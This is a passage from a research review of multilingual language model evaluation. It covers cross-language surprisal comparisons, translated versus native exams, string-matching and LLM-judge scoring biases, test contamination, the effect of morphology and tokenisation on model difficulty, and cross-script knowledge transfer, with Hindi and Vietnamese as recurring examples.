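Total surprise is only comparable across languages if the sentences express the same content. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) argue that even this is not enough, because a model's surprise depends on the wording and the same meaning can be worded in many ways. In their invented example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*, while an English model has 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both English sentences are acceptable translations, so which model looks better depends on which translation is used.

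They tested this on about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions by human translators. Two were ordinary translations, and two were paraphrases that changed the wording as much as possible. A comparison counted as inconsistent if the English score fell between the lowest and highest German scores, because the choice of German version would then decide which language had the better score. This happened for 47 to 52% of sentences, depending on the score and the model.

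The inconsistency mostly disappeared in averages. The average surprise per token was 6.91 for English and between 6.43 and 6.64 for the four original German sets, so German was easier to predict in all four. Poelman and de Lhoneux then regrouped the German versions by difficulty, putting the easiest version of each sentence in one set, the next easiest in another, and so on. The averages for these new sets ranged from 5.89 to 7.23. A researcher with the easiest set would conclude that German is easier to predict than English, and one with the hardest set would conclude the opposite.

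A translator makes some sentences easier to predict and others harder, and much of this cancels out over an ordinary test set. A consistent habit, such as wordiness, would not cancel out. Poelman and de Lhoneux found a possible case in models trained on United Nations documents. French stood out as hard to predict on a score that ranks languages exactly as total surprise does, although it was easier to predict than English per token. They attributed the high score to the length of the French translations.

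They did not apply total surprise to the German versions. Their "negative log-likelihood" is an average per token, so it has the same bias as perplexity. *Apples to Apples?* repeats the test with total surprise, using only the two ordinary translations. English ranked ahead of both, and ahead of sets made by taking the easier or the harder translation of each sentence. With perplexity, the choice of translation could change the ranking. Rankings by total surprise were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer but became stable at around 500.

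The study excludes the paraphrases because they may carry different information. For example, "Can you play chess?" might mean "Do you have a board with you?", while "Do you know how to play chess?" does not. The distinction is reasonable, but excluding the paraphrases also removes the hardest cases, and by the study's own account, including them could change the result. The study also covers only English and German. Finally, a ranking can stabilise as sentences are added and still be wrong, because adding sentences reduces random variation but not a bias that affects all of them.

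### Do translations carry equal information?

Comparing skill by total surprise assumes that a sentence and its translation carry equal amounts of information, but languages differ in what they require a speaker to mention. A Hindi speaker who says "I am going" must choose between *maĩ jā rahā hū̃* (a man) and *maĩ jā rahī hū̃* (a woman), while the English sentence doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. If both forms are equally likely and the context gives no clue, the Hindi verb adds one bit of surprise even for a perfect model. Vietnamese can leave out the past marker *đã* where English has to mark the tense, so a Vietnamese translation may carry less information than the English original.

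Linguists disagree about whether such differences balance out over a whole text. *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges that total surprise may reflect both a model's skill and the density of information in a language. It still argues that total surprise is the least biased of the common scores, because the remaining bias comes from the language and not from the tokeniser or the encoding. That is a good reason to prefer it for comparing languages, but a small gap between Hindi and English could still come from the verbs alone rather than from a difference in skill.

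### What a translated exam measures

A model that predicts text well may still answer questions incorrectly, so researchers also use exams. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Of the datasets' language versions, 56% were translations from English, 36% were written in the language itself, and 8% were partly adapted.

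Translation can introduce grammatical errors that make a question harder. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, examined MLAMA, a test of factual knowledge in 53 languages. Its makers translated patterns such as "[X] was born in [Y]" once per language and then inserted names. The Russian pattern has a masculine verb, which is wrong for a woman such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, and the city stays in its dictionary form where Russian requires a case ending. Semenov and Sennrich used Google Translate to translate whole sentences instead, and tested Llama-2, a model from 2023, on both versions. With the whole-sentence translations, Llama-2 ranked the right answer first for 59% of facts in Russian, up from 51%, and 67% in Czech, up from 58%, but its score in Croatian hardly changed.

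Vietnamese was also among the languages that gained most. Its words have no grammatical endings to correct, so the gain must have come from better word choice or phrasing. Badly written questions therefore caused part of what looked like missing knowledge in these languages.

Even a correct translation differs from text that someone wrote in the language. It tends to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional, with traces of the original language, a style researchers call translationese. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, measured the difference by training small models on English text machine-translated from 24 languages. With up to a gigabyte of training text, the best of them had a perplexity of 21.0 on English web pages, compared with 15.3 for a model trained on native English. These scores are comparable because all the models share a tokeniser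 and a test text, although the native model had some advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test.

Kunz also cites earlier evidence that translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones. Mistranslation lowers scores, but the simpler style of translated text can raise them, so a Hindi score on a translated exam may reflect both effects.

Even a perfectly translated test can be unfair if its subject matter is more relevant to speakers of one language than another. A question about the powers of the US Senate is just as clear in Hindi, but it tests knowledge that few Hindi speakers need. This problem affects mathematics least, so *Apples to Apples?* considers well-translated maths exams among the more comparable ones.

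The alternative is an exam written locally. Indonesian, Chinese, Korean, Turkish and Arabic each have their own version of MMLU. Scores on local exams match people's preferences between models better than scores on translated ones, but scores from different local exams can't be compared with one another. If a model gets 75% on both the Korean and Indonesian exams, the Korean questions may still have been harder.

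Grammar tests are also hard to compare across languages. MultiBLiMP, which covers many languages, checks whether a model assigns higher probability to verbs that agree with their subjects. It has only seven items for Gujarati, and the task wouldn't work in Vietnamese because Vietnamese verbs never change form.

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) has 3,471 questions about India, each in English and 19 other languages, so the difficulty is matched across languages and the subject is more familiar to Indian users. However, all the questions come from one English pool. A planned extension would have people in each region write a fifth of the questions.

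### When the marking rejects a right answer

Many tests score short written answers by exact match, which gives a mark only if the model's answer is the same string of characters as the answer key. Suppose a Hindi reading test asks who ate the bread (*roṭī kisne khāī?*), and the key lists the dictionary form *laṛkā* ("boy"). A model that replies *laṛke ne* is right, because *laṛkā* becomes *laṛke* before *ne*, but exact match gives it no marks. The same knowledge would earn the mark in English, where the key and the answer would both be *the boy*, and in Vietnamese, where both would be *cậu bé*.

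Searching for the key inside a longer answer doesn't help, since *laṛke ne* does not contain *laṛkā*. A program could cut off the endings and compare only the stems, which would accept *laṛke*. But if it cut every final vowel, it would also wrongly accept *laṛkī* ("girl"). Lemmatisation is safer because it looks up the dictionary form of each word, so *laṛke* becomes *laṛkā* and *laṛkī* stays as it is.

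Scores based on exact word matches can penalise correct answers in languages whose words change form. *Evaluation and Ranking of Machine Translated Output in Hindi Language* (2014) argues that BLEU, a translation score of this kind, suits Hindi badly because of the language's word endings, free word order and many synonyms. It describes a Hindi version of another score, METEOR, which also accepts words with the same stem or meaning. In *BHASA* (2023), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, an answer from GPT-4 was marked wrong because the model had changed a noun's case to fit the question. The paper suggests lemmatisation, which reduces words to their dictionary forms, as a fairer method.

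Spelling variation also lowers scores. The Hindi word for "Hindi" can be correctly spelled हिंदी or हिन्दी. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, string matching gave scores 17 to 25 percentage points lower than a language model acting as judge, and the gap was largest where a word in an Indian language had more than one accepted spelling. Part of the gap could also come from the judge accepting wrong answers.

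Some tests still use string matching. *PolyFact* (2026) uses it for one test in 17 languages, including Turkish and Hungarian, after standardising capitals, punctuation and the different ways a computer can store the same character. These steps don't remove differences in word endings. The test also stops each answer after ten tokens, which leaves room for fewer words in languages where the tokeniser splits words into many pieces. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), in Hindi and Telugu, first checks short answers for an exact match, then has GPT-4.1 judge any that fail. This allows correct answers in unexpected forms to be accepted, but the marks then depend on how well GPT-4.1 judges Hindi.

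### Judges that grade languages differently

A language model acting as judge can recognise that *laṛke ne* and *laṛkā* name the same boy. It can also grade long answers, which have no answer key. But its standards may change with the language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic graders the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Four were general language models that graded from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers use to score answers during training.

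The language models' average grades for identical content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most and least generously graded languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest grades, while Italian, French and Spanish received some of the lowest. The reward models scored English lowest. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, and GPT-4.1-mini placed Vietnamese among its three most generously graded languages on one set of questions. If a chatbot's Hindi answers deserved 3.6 and its English answers 4.0, a judge that added half a point in Hindi would score the Hindi answers higher.

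The usual test of a judge checks whether it prefers the better of two answers in the same language. This test misses the bias because adding half a point to both scores doesn't change which is higher. One reward model chose correctly in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. But with the same pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Zhou and colleagues found that graders tend to give higher scores to text that is less predictable to them, but predictability did not explain the whole difference between languages.

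Newer judges are more consistent across languages, at least when an answer is plainly right or wrong. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) gave three of them multiple-choice questions, each with a proposed answer, in English and 22 other languages. Jev is a low-cost model that outputs probabilities for a decision rather than text. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict as it had in English.

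| Judge | Same verdict as in English | Correct verdicts, all languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Jev | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 82.9% |

Jev's agreement with its English verdicts was 77.5% in Yoruba and 96.8% in Albanian, although the benchmark counts both languages as low-resource. In the low-resource group, Jev's new errors mostly came from accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English, while Qwen's mostly came from rejecting right answers. As judges, Jev would therefore make a chatbot look better in Yoruba than it is, and Qwen would make it look worse.

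Quality is harder to judge than correctness. When the same three models rated responses in 47 language varieties, their ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. GPT-6.1's consistency in checking exam answers doesn't guarantee that it would grade a Hindi essay by the same standard as an English one.

The language of the judge's instructions can also affect its grades. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested four open-weight judges on mostly human-written texts in 27 languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average grade by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Gemma 3 had given unusually low grades under the plain English instructions, so part of the increase brought it back to the other judges' level. Liu and colleagues found almost no difference in Jev's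 accuracy between English and translated instructions.

LLM judges may also favour writing that sounds translated. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o has this bias, most strongly in low-resource languages. A chatbot that writes stiff, English-sounding Yoruba could then outscore one that writes natural Yoruba.

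Few studies guard against these problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 33 papers that used such judges outside English and finds that most of the researchers relied on a single judge and tended to trust it too much. A simple safeguard would be to first have the judge grade professional translations of the same answers. Any difference in grades between languages would then come from the judge or the translation rather than the chatbot being tested.

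### Thin coverage and memorised tests

Many languages have too few tests to reveal when one of them is flawed. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 36% of the languages in their survey appear in only one dataset, though they also give the number as 48 of 219, which would be 22%. Hindi is among the best covered, with at least 19 datasets. The ten languages with the most resources, on a common six-level scale, each have tests for about 14 kinds of task, while the 160 languages on the three lowest levels typically have tests for one to three, often translation or sentiment.

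A test also loses its value if its questions were in the model's training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of this in seven recent models by comparing how they performed on the original questions and on nine paraphrases of each. They found them in 68% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in 46% for MGSM, a set of maths problems. For Global-MMLU, the figure was under 2%.

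In a second check, models were asked to pick the original wording of a question from a set that included altered copies, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They chose correctly for 44% of the English questions in MGSM and 30% of those in other languages. If a model remembers more of the English questions, its English score rises, and the gap in skill between English and other languages looks wider than it is. But the check is less reliable outside English, because another model writes the altered copies and does it worse in some languages.

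The sentences researchers use to compare total surprise may have leaked into training data too. Earlier studies found signs that FLORES was in the training data of all seven models they checked, while the paraphrase method flagged only 1.2% of combinations. If a model has memorised a sentence in one language, its total surprise for that sentence will be lower in that language, whatever its general skill.

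Developers rarely give enough information to settle such doubts. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that developers reported no multilingual test for 35% of them. Developers reported checking for leaked questions for only three releases, and none of those checks tested whether a leak in one language had raised scores in another.

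## Is a language with rich morphology harder for a model?

Small models usually predict text less well in languages whose words take many forms, at least when a standard tokeniser splits the words. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether this is due to the word forms or to the tokenisers and the amount of training text. The best open-weight models now almost always pick the right verb form in Hindi, so rich morphology doesn't prevent good performance. It may still make a language harder to learn from little text.

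### Many forms, each of them rare

English has two forms of *boy*, not counting the possessive, while Hindi has four (*laṛkā*, *laṛke*, *laṛkõ* and *laṛko*). If a model reads 1,000 mentions of boys in each language, it sees each English form 500 times on average and each Hindi form 250 times. It might see *laṛko*, which speakers use only to call to several boys, a few times. Turkish is a more extreme case. Arnett and Bergen's *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* cites an estimate that one Turkish root can have millions of forms, most of which a model will never see in training.

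The argument from these numbers is that the model gets fewer examples of each form and must rely more on general rules to connect the forms. How much this matters depends on the tokeniser. If it splits *evlerinizden* ("from your houses") into *ev-ler-iniz-den*, the model sees four common pieces instead of one rare word.

Regular endings could even make a language easier for a model. Arnett and Bergen point out that children acquire complex morphology earlier when it is uniform and transparent, and that adults master their own language equally well whatever its type. But a child hears words in situations that help explain them, while a language model has only text, so these findings may not apply to models.

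### Early studies and the role of the tokeniser

Cotterell and colleagues (2018) trained models on European Parliament proceedings in 21 languages. The models were worse at prediction in languages with more inflectional categories. According to the survey by Shani and colleagues, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form.

This suggests that the difficulty came from the endings, but not that the models handled them badly, because text without endings contains less to predict. For example, if *khāyā* and *khāī* ("ate", masculine and feminine) both become the dictionary form *khānā*, the model no longer has to predict gender.

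Gerz and colleagues (2018) also found that morphological type mattered, this time in 50 languages. The number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words predicted difficulty even better. Mielke and colleagues (2019) tested 69 languages on translations of the Bible and could not reproduce the link with inflectional categories. In their study, the predictor of difficulty was the number of different words or, for models that read single characters, the average word length.

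In *Morphology Matters*, Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve the disagreement using 145 Bible translations in 92 languages. They measured total surprisal per verse, which, unlike perplexity, isn't biased by the number of tokens. They also compared three ways of splitting the text: by character, with byte-pair encoding, and with Morfessor, a program that looks for pieces resembling morphemes. For example, byte-pair encoding kept the Turkish word *kılıçla* ("with the sword") whole, while Morfessor split it into *kılıç* ("sword") and *-la* ("with").

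The table shows how closely surprise correlated with each of two properties of the text. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the languages by surprise gives the same order as ranking them by that property.

| How the text was split | Correlation with number of different words | Correlation with average word length |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 0.19 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Morfessor | 0.50 | 0.30 |
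| Byte-pair encoding | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The link with morphology was therefore strong under the standard method and weak when the model read characters. Morfessor also gave lower surprise than byte-pair encoding in 66 of the 92 languages. Park and colleagues could use analysers with hand-written grammar rules for seven languages, including Turkish, Finnish and English, and these gave the best results.

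They also tested twelve grammatical features from the World Atlas of Language Structures. Six were associated with surprisal when the text was split by byte-pair encoding, but none were when it was split into characters. For instance, languages without case endings were easier to model. The number of categories that a verb expresses, on which Vietnamese scores 0 and English 2, made no significant difference.

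Mielke and colleagues and Park and colleagues agree that the number of different words in a text predicts difficulty. Mielke and colleagues treat this number as a simple statistic of the text, while Park and colleagues treat it as an approximate measure of morphology, since a Bible translation contains more different words if the language has more endings. Park and colleagues' interpretation is reasonable, but the count also depends on spelling. German spelling joins compounds into single words, which raises the count, and Vietnamese spelling puts spaces inside words, which lowers it.

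Park and colleagues set the number of byte-pair merges at 0.4 times the number of different words, so languages with many word forms got larger vocabularies and fewer examples of each token. This could have exaggerated the effect, but it probably didn't, because they got nearly identical results when they repeated the test with fixed numbers of merges.

A more serious limitation is the small amount of training data. The models were LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, and each learned from about 17,000 verses, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. A word form that occurs once in 17,000 verses may occur many thousands of times in a modern training set.

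### Three explanations for the gap

Arnett and Bergen first checked whether the gap existed in newer models. Their largest comparison used 1,989 small models, each trained on a single language with matching numbers of tokens, and covered 252 languages. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, had higher perplexity than fusional ones, even after they controlled for model size, amount of training data and language family. They then tested three possible causes.

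Arnett and Bergen found no support for the idea that agglutinative languages are harder for models because tokenisers split their words in the wrong places. They created MorphScore to test this. It checks whether a tokeniser puts a boundary at one chosen point in a word, usually between the stem and its ending, as in *book-s* rather than *boo-ks*. In 22 languages, half agglutinative and half fusional, the tokenisers did better on the agglutinative ones, finding the boundary in 66.3% of cases compared with 53.3%. Higher MorphScores weren't associated with lower perplexity either.

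Tokenisers might instead use their vocabularies less efficiently in agglutinative languages. These languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same text, but the number of tokens was unrelated to perplexity. How evenly a tokeniser used its vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for morphological type.

The remaining explanation is that the training text for agglutinative languages contained less content. Arnett and Bergen tested this with the Goldfish models, whose developers had scaled each language's training text by its byte premium to even out the content. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time, and the usual cutoff is 5%.

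Arnett and Bergen conclude that unequal amounts of training data explain most of the gap, and that a language's morphological type does not make it harder for a model.

### What else changed between the tests

Poelman and colleagues reanalysed the study and argue that it can't support this conclusion. The Goldfish models differed from the earlier ones in much more than the scaling of their training text.

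| | Test of word splits | Test of vocabulary efficiency | Test of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages with usable results | 22 | 53 | 149 |
| Vocabulary size | 32,000 | 32,000 | 50,000 |
| Text used to build the tokeniser | 10,000 lines | 10,000 lines | 100 MiB |

Only three languages appear in all three tests. If the gap shrank in the last test, the cause could be the scaled training text, the larger vocabulary, the better tokeniser or the different languages.

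It is unclear how much the gap shrank, because Arnett and Bergen report this comparison of averages for the Goldfish models but not for the earlier ones. A p-value of 0.077 means that the evidence for a gap falls short of the usual threshold, not that the gap has gone. Four models had perplexities above 300, three of them for agglutinative languages, and a few such values can distort both the averages and the test.

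Arnett and Bergen's own figures are another reason for doubt. The earlier models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, and agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same text. Models for those languages were therefore trained on about 3% less content on average, which seems too little to produce a clear gap in performance.

Poelman and colleagues also object that MorphScore gives a perfect score to both *gather-ed* and *g-a-t-h-e-r-e-d*, since each has a boundary before *-ed*. F1, which also penalises wrong boundaries, is 1 for *gather-ed* but 0.25 for *g-a-t-h-e-r-e-d*, where only one of the seven boundaries is correct (precision 1/7, recall 1).

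MorphScore also ignores most of the boundaries in a long agglutinative word. Turkish *arabaları* consists of *araba* ("car"), the plural *-lar* and a further ending, *-ı*. MorphScore checks only the boundary after *araba*, so the split *araba-ları* passes although it leaves the two endings together, and *arabalar-ı* fails although it separates them. Arnett and Bergen used one boundary per word so that languages with more boundaries would not skew the comparison. As a result, the score measures little of how a tokenizer handles the endings that make agglutinative languages different.

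Poelman and colleagues measured how well tokenisers matched all the morpheme boundaries in words from 13 languages. Agglutinative languages did not score consistently higher or lower than the others. Hungarian and Finnish are both agglutinative, but their F1 scores were 0.56 and 0.25, with English in between at 0.40. In almost every language, tokenisers missed boundaries between endings more often than the boundary after the stem.

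The byte premium is hard to separate from morphology. If a language needs more bytes partly because its words carry more endings, extra training text makes up for the effect of those endings. So when extra text closes a gap, morphology may have no effect, or the extra text may be compensating for it. In either case, the remedy for a developer is more training text.

### Counting what can follow each token

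Poelman and colleagues propose a different way to measure how much difficulty morphology creates. A model predicts one token at a time, so the task should be harder when many different tokens can come next. For each token *t*, they count the different tokens that follow it directly within a word:

variety(*t*) = number of different tokens *t′* for which *f*(*t*, *t′*) > 0

Here *f*(*t*, *t′*) is the number of times *t′* comes directly after *t*. Suppose a tokeniser splits each of the four Hindi forms of "boy" into *laṛk* and an ending. *Laṛk* then has a variety of 4 (*-ā*, *-e*, *-õ* and *-o*), while the English token *boy* has a variety of 1 (*-s*). Common tokens would score higher just by occurring more often, so Poelman and colleagues count within windows of 1,000 following tokens. They then average over the vocabulary, leaving out tokens that nearly always stand alone as whole words.

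They applied the measure to European Parliament proceedings, which don't exist in Hindi or Vietnamese, and to web text. The last column uses a version that also counts tokens on the other side of a space.

| Language | Parliament proceedings | Web text | Web text, counting across spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | not available | 3.37 | 24.34 |
| English | 2.12 | 5.74 | 26.24 |
| Hindi | not available | 6.79 | 28.70 |
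| Polish | 4.74 | 10.47 | 28.49 |
| Finnish | 7.14 | 14.49 | 37.74 |

Hindi's figure is much closer to that of English than to that of Finnish. One reason may be that Hindi writes markers such as *ne* as separate words, so they don't count as continuations of a noun. The low Vietnamese figure partly reflects spelling, because the count stops at every space and Vietnamese puts a space after each syllable. When the count continues past spaces, Vietnamese is almost level with English, and the Finnish figure drops from 2.5 times the English figure to about 1.4 times.

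The difficulty depends on how evenly the possible continuations occur, as well as how many there are. Ten possible endings cause little trouble if one of them occurs 99% of the time. Poelman and colleagues therefore also measure evenness, on a scale where 1 means all continuations are equally common. In the parliamentary text, English scores 0.16, Polish 0.31 and Finnish 0.37, so the options in Finnish are harder to choose between as well as more numerous.

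The measure is more informative than labels such as "fusional", which group English and Polish together despite their very different scores. But the score depends heavily on the kind of text. English scores 5.74 on web pages, higher than Polish does on parliamentary speeches. Poelman and colleagues also have not tested whether a higher score leads to worse prediction. It may not, because a Finnish ending that is hard to predict often has the same function as a separate word in English, which the model would also have to predict.

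In their survey, Shani and colleagues argue that the same grammatical feature can cause trouble with one tokeniser or amount of training text and hardly any with another. Park and colleagues' correlations fit this view well, since they rise from 0.19 to 0.80 when only the splitting method changes. Shani and colleagues also claim that morphology matters much less once training content is equal, but this claim rests partly on a disputed result from Arnett and Bergen.

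### Can current models choose the right word form?

Tests of grammatical agreement measure how well a model handles grammar more directly than prediction scores, which measure how well it predicts a text overall. In English, for example, a model has to give "Many details remain to be worked out" a higher probability than "Many details remains to be worked out". In Hindi, it might have to give *laṛkī roṭī khātī hai* ("the girl eats bread") a higher probability than the same sentence with the masculine *khātā*.

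Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested models on 121,305 such pairs from the MultiBLiMP benchmark in 101 languages. The table shows the share of pairs that four models got right before any training to follow instructions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | English | Hindi | Icelandic | Hungarian | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
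| Gemma 4 31B | 98.4% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 93.4% | 97.9% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.3% | 99.3% | 84.4% | 97.0% | 91.2% |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 98.7% | 67.0% | 69.5% | 98.2% | 94.6% |

Three of the four models do slightly better in Hindi than in English. Even the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, gets 90.8% of the Hindi pairs right. The exception is TinyAya, a small multilingual model from Cohere, which gets 67.0%. Hindi grammar is the same for every model, so this low score must come from how TinyAya was built or trained.

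The scores don't follow morphological type either. Hungarian and Finnish are agglutinative and Icelandic is fusional, like English, yet Icelandic has the lowest or second-lowest score in every row. The amount of text available in a language is a better guide to its score. Chen and Jumelet grouped languages by their number of tokens in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The largest models from six model families averaged 97.9% in languages with more than 100 billion tokens and 65.3% in those with 10 million or fewer. The second group includes ancient languages such as Hittite and Gothic, so its average is a poor guide to how models handle small living languages.

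Some evidence suggests that rare forms are more fragile. Training to follow instructions lowered Gemma 4 31B's average from 85.6% to 76.1%. Among pairs it had previously got right, the model now got wrong 37% of those with dual forms, which refer to exactly two people or things, compared with 22% for plurals and 12% for the third person. This fits the argument that rare forms are harder to learn. However, few languages have a dual, so something else about those languages could explain part of the difference.

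Some of the overall drop may also come from the test format. Chen and Jumelet gave the trained models each sentence inside a chat template, where a sentence without a request is unusual. When they instead asked Gemma 4 which of the two sentences was correct, its score fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%.

MultiBLiMP covers agreement between a verb or participle and its subject, so it doesn't test Hindi sentences like *laṛke ne roṭī khāī*, where the verb agrees with the object, *roṭī* (bread). Its task, choosing between two finished sentences, is also easier than writing a long Hindi text with every ending correct.

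### Why Vietnamese needs a different test

Vietnamese isn't among the 101 languages. Its verbs never change form, so an agreement test would have no wrong form to include. A model can't make agreement errors in Vietnamese, but that isn't evidence of how well it handles the rest of Vietnamese grammar.

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests models on words such as *anymore*, which normally need a negative or similar context. "She does not drink milk anymore" is correct, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. This rule doesn't depend on agreement. The benchmark has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. Twelve multilingual models averaged 98.5% in English, 95.8% in Hindi, 94.6% in Turkish, 92.4% in Chinese and 77.7% in Icelandic.

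Vietnamese is missing here too. Chinese is the nearest substitute, as its words also hardly change form, but it has only 34 pairs. A Vietnamese version would need care, because removing a word can leave a sentence that is still correct. For example, without the negative *không*, *Cậu bé không ăn gì* ("The boy doesn't eat anything") becomes the question "What does the boy eat?" Classifiers, the words that Vietnamese places between a number and a noun, might work better. "A dog" is *một con chó*, with the classifier for animals, and *một cái chó*, with the classifier for objects, is wrong.

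The Turkish results show how morphology, tokenisation and the amount of training text can together affect a model's accuracy. Turkish expresses negation with an ending inside the verb, so *geldi* means "came" and *gelmedi* means "did not come". The Goldfish model trained on 100 megabytes of Turkish got 62.7% of the pairs right, while the one trained on a gigabyte got 93.2%. Güven and colleagues also tested seven single-language models trained on aligned text of about 20 million words. The Turkish model was the last to learn the pattern, probably because of how the tokeniser splits the negative ending.

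Agglutination alone doesn't explain the weak start in Turkish. Finnish is also agglutinative, though it expresses negation with a separate word, and the Finnish model scored 95.2% with the same amount of data, 100 megabytes. The Dutch model scored only 66.6%, although Dutch has far fewer endings than Turkish.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Poelman and colleagues describe an experiment that would isolate the effect of byte-premium scaling. Researchers would train two models for each language, with the same tokeniser, design and test sentences. One would get 10 megabytes of text and the other 10 megabytes multiplied by the byte premium. The result to test is the change in the gap between the two types of language:

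effect of scaling = gap with equal bytes − gap with equal content

Ideally, the training texts would be translations of one another. Researchers could then match content by using the whole translation, without estimating a byte premium. If the English text had 10 megabytes and its Hindi translation 26, one Hindi model would train on all 26 to match the English content, and the other on only the first 10 to match the English size. Total surprise on parallel sentences would be a fairer score than perplexity. Researchers can train small models on parallel text in several languages, as they did for the fifty in *Apples to Apples?* and those that Güven and colleagues tested.

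To separate the effects of morphology and tokenisation, the researchers would repeat the training with byte-pair encoding, splits at morpheme boundaries and single characters. If the gap closed under all three methods once each language had the full translation, unequal content would be the cause. If it closed only with splits at morpheme boundaries, the cause would be the standard tokeniser.

A gap that survived every method could come from the word forms or from some other difference between the languages. To help tell these apart, researchers could replace the many endings in Turkish text with a smaller set of separate words that express the same meanings, then train a new model on the result. If total surprise were clearly lower for the rewritten text than for the original, the word forms themselves would be making Turkish harder.

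## How do differences in vocabulary and script affect what a model carries over?

A model can sometimes use a fact it learned in one language to answer a question in another, but it does so less reliably when the languages use different scripts. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) estimates that a shared script raises the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 percentage points. Words with the same meaning can also help by linking what a model learns in different languages. But many words have no exact equivalent, so a translated question may contain more or less information than the original.

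### Words that do not match

English *rice* is *lúa* in Vietnamese when it is growing, *gạo* when it is uncooked grain and *cơm* when it is cooked. Hindi has separate words for a mother's brother (*māmā*) and a father's younger brother (*chāchā*), so a translator has to find out or guess which one "my uncle" means. English also has separate words where other languages have one. Hindi *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and Vietnamese *xanh* covers both blue and green. Shani and colleagues note that verbs of motion differ too. An English speaker says "she ran out", with the manner of movement in the verb, while a Spanish speaker says *salió corriendo*, "she exited running".

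A model can miss the connection between related words when they are written in different scripts, as with English *train* and Hindi ट्रेन. Vietnamese *đại học* ("university") comes from Chinese 大学, and Hindi and Urdu share *kitāb* ("book") but write it in Devanagari and a form of the Arabic script, respectively. Shared spelling can also mislead a model, since Vietnamese *to* ("big") and *do* ("because of") look like English words but have different meanings.

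### One English prompt, several translations

English has one ordinary word for "you", and Hindi has three. *Tū* is for intimates, small children and God, *tum* is for friends and younger people, and *āp* is for elders and strangers. The verb changes with the pronoun, so "Can you help me?" ends in *saktā hai*, *sakte ho* or *sakte haĩ*. Each has a feminine form for addressing a woman or girl, making six translations in all.

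Vietnamese speakers usually use kinship terms for both "you" and "I", even with strangers.

| "Can you help me?" | Literal "you" and "I" | Who is probably speaking |
|---|---|---|
| *Anh giúp em được không?* | older brother, younger sibling | someone asking a slightly older man |
| *Em giúp anh được không?* | younger sibling, older brother | a man asking someone slightly younger |
| *Cháu giúp bà được không?* | grandchild, grandmother | an elderly woman asking a child or young adult |
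| *Bạn giúp tôi được không?* | friend, neutral "I" | anyone, with no particular relationship |

*Em* means "I" in the first row and "you" in the second, so a model has to work out from the whole sentence who is asking whom.

Suppose a researcher translates "What can I take to sleep better?" into Vietnamese to check whether a chatbot gives the same advice as in English. The English question gives no hint of the speaker's age, but in Vietnamese a speaker who uses *cháu* for "I" is probably young, and one who uses *bà* is an elderly woman. Sleeping pills carry different risks for these two speakers, so good advice would differ too. Different answers in English and Vietnamese could therefore be a sensible response to the extra information rather than an inconsistency between languages.

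The choice of Hindi pronoun may also affect the tone of the answer, because the pronouns tend to occur in different kinds of text. Instruction manuals use *āp*, while *tū* is common in film songs and prayers. A researcher could measure this effect by sending the same prompt with each of the three pronouns and comparing the Hindi answers with each other before comparing any of them with English.

### Is a fact learned in one language available in another?

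A model that scores well on exams in both English and Hindi may have read the same facts in both languages, so its scores don't show that facts carry over from one to the other. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn therefore used questions about local knowledge that probably appears in only one or a few languages, such as details of a Serbian monastery. The questions came from two existing tests, ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, which cover 12 and 31 languages.

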